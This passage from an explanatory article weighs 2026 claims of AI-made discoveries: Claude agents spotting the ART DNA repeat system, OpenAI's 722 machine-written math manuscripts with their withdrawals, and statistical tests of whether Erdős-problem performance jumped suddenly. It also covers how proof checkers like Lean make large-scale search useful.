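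If Mestre's account is right, people already knew about ART but had not published it. Claude's work would still have some value as evidence, because a system that finds something by itself shows the same skill whether or not a laboratory in Copenhagen already knows the answer. The fourth test matters more here, and the public evidence does not settle it. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not publish the exact prompts. Yoon and colleagues traced the moment when the model noticed the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the model saw the pattern for itself, but it does not explain why the agents were looking in that part of the data.

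A cleaner experiment would use published prompts to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first wrote about the repeats. If that model also found ART, leaked knowledge could not explain the result.

The finding also only partly meets the other two tests. The repeats exist, and data from an earlier experiment on infected bacteria show that the virus makes plenty of RNA from them. But nobody knows what ART does. The gaps between its repeats are several times longer than in CRISPR, and it lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls the finding preliminary in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

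### Seven hundred manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, or more if it also solved some that OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

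Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. For the rest, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own checks until mathematicians work through the arguments. Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because a sign error in one affected the other two, and that it revised 14 more.

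Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 have been corrected or withdrawn, but more may contain errors, since few people could have read many of them so soon. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

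Mathematicians disagree about the collection's value. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof that nobody can follow still settles its question, but it gives mathematicians few ideas to use elsewhere.

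OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the model had. But some of the questions are so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the questions, a task that Bloom's benchmark leaves to people. Choosing many obscure questions is easier than choosing important ones, however. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve, which would help to show whether the model has good judgement.

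The manuscripts followed a dispute over credit similar to the one about ART. In September, OpenAI had published the same model's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A proof checker cannot resolve such a dispute because it tests whether an argument is valid, not where it came from.

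### Whether the onset was sudden

According to Quanta Magazine, many mathematicians have described the 2026 results as a phase transition in what AI models can do. The dates seem to fit that description. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded only 1 to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Astra produced ten more results in August. By October 29, people and machines had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, all of which had been open in August.

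Epoch's fixed-budget run is the most careful comparison of models, but it is too small to establish a jump. Suppose Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good. They both failed on 66 problems, which therefore do not favour either model. On each of the other two, only one model succeeded, and it was equally likely to be either. The chance that Astra would win both is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The chance that one or the other model would win both is twice that, or 0.5. This is the two-sided p-value of a paired test, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Even if all the differences favoured Astra, the run would have needed at least six of them to get below 0.05, since five would give 0.0625 and six would give 0.031.

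The result also depends slightly on how Epoch measured spending. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch used Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's runs therefore cost up to about $570 per problem, and its disproof of problem 1 cost $405. Epoch did not count that disproof because it cost more than $300. Counting it would give three differences and a p-value of 0.25.

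Astra's repeated attempts are stronger evidence that it is better than the older models, at least on two problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300, so its original successes were probably not luck. The four older models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. Eight failures would happen only 0.4% of the time if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, but 43% of the time if each had a 10% chance. The older models may therefore have lacked the ability or had it only weakly, and more attempts would help to tell which.

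Later experiments suggest that some of the ability existed earlier. After the unit distance result, a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* uses this case to argue that a claimed jump needs controls, since a company may have succeeded by searching through many problems or by prompting its model better. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a similar observation that Sol and Claude Fable 5 could both prove one of Astra's algebra results in an ordinary chat.

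These reproductions do not show that the older models would have made the discoveries first. Once people know that a problem can be solved, they can keep asking a model to try it, and they may reveal to the model whether to look for a proof or a disproof. But if an older model can solve a problem as soon as someone asks, part of the jump came from people choosing to give models that problem.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have already solved, found a smaller rise. In October, OpenAI's model, tested directly, correctly answered seven problems out of ten, compared with five in the previous batch. The best system, which combines many calls to Astra, went from seven to nine. The batches contained different problems, so a difference of two could easily come from one batch being easier. The model's cost fell from $117 to $36, which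 may matter more for the number of discoveries, because the same money buys three times as many attempts.

The number of discoveries depends on both a model's ability and how much effort people put into using it. A laboratory that tries 100 problems with a 2% success rate should solve about two. If the success rate rises to 8% and the laboratory tries 4,000 problems, it should solve about 320, or 160 times as many, although the success rate has only quadrupled. Publishing all the results on one day, as OpenAI did in October, makes the rise look even sharper.

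### What text, search and checking contributed

Swanson needed only published text and his own judgement. It is harder to isolate how much text contributed to the recent results, because language models learn from so much of it in training. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test on conjectures about number sequences, in which access to the offline collection of papers made no difference to accuracy. This suggests that looking up papers was not the main obstacle in that test, but the models may still have needed what they had already learned from mathematical text.

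Poor citations make it even harder to tell what a model took from earlier work. In First Proof's October test, reviewers thought only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to the literature. A reader of the other six would have to trace the sources before judging how much was new.

For ART, the raw material was DNA, which reading about enzymes could not replace. Text still helped the agent recognise why a row of repeats might be interesting, because biologists had already written extensively about CRISPR.

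Search accounts for a large part of the cost. Epoch's official run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 other problems without solving any.

Search is useful only if someone or something can pick out the successes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 candidate ideas, of which ten are right:

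| Check | Right ideas kept | Wrong ideas kept | Share of kept ideas that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Keeps 90% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Keeps 90% of right ideas and 1% of wrong ones | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Keeps half of the right ideas and no wrong ones | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The last row resembles a proof checker such as Lean. A checker can reject good ideas, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an 18-page proof about the unit distance conjecture became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. But a proof that passes is almost certainly correct, so a company can search through thousands of failed attempts without asking a mathematician to read them.

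Biology has no such checker, so biologists have to run experiments to go beyond what is already known, and robots are still poor at the delicate one-off tasks they involve. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that automation was not close to replacing a good student at this work. Claude's agents took 21 hours to pick ART out of more than 200,000 candidates, and Anthropic's human scientists now have to find out what it does.
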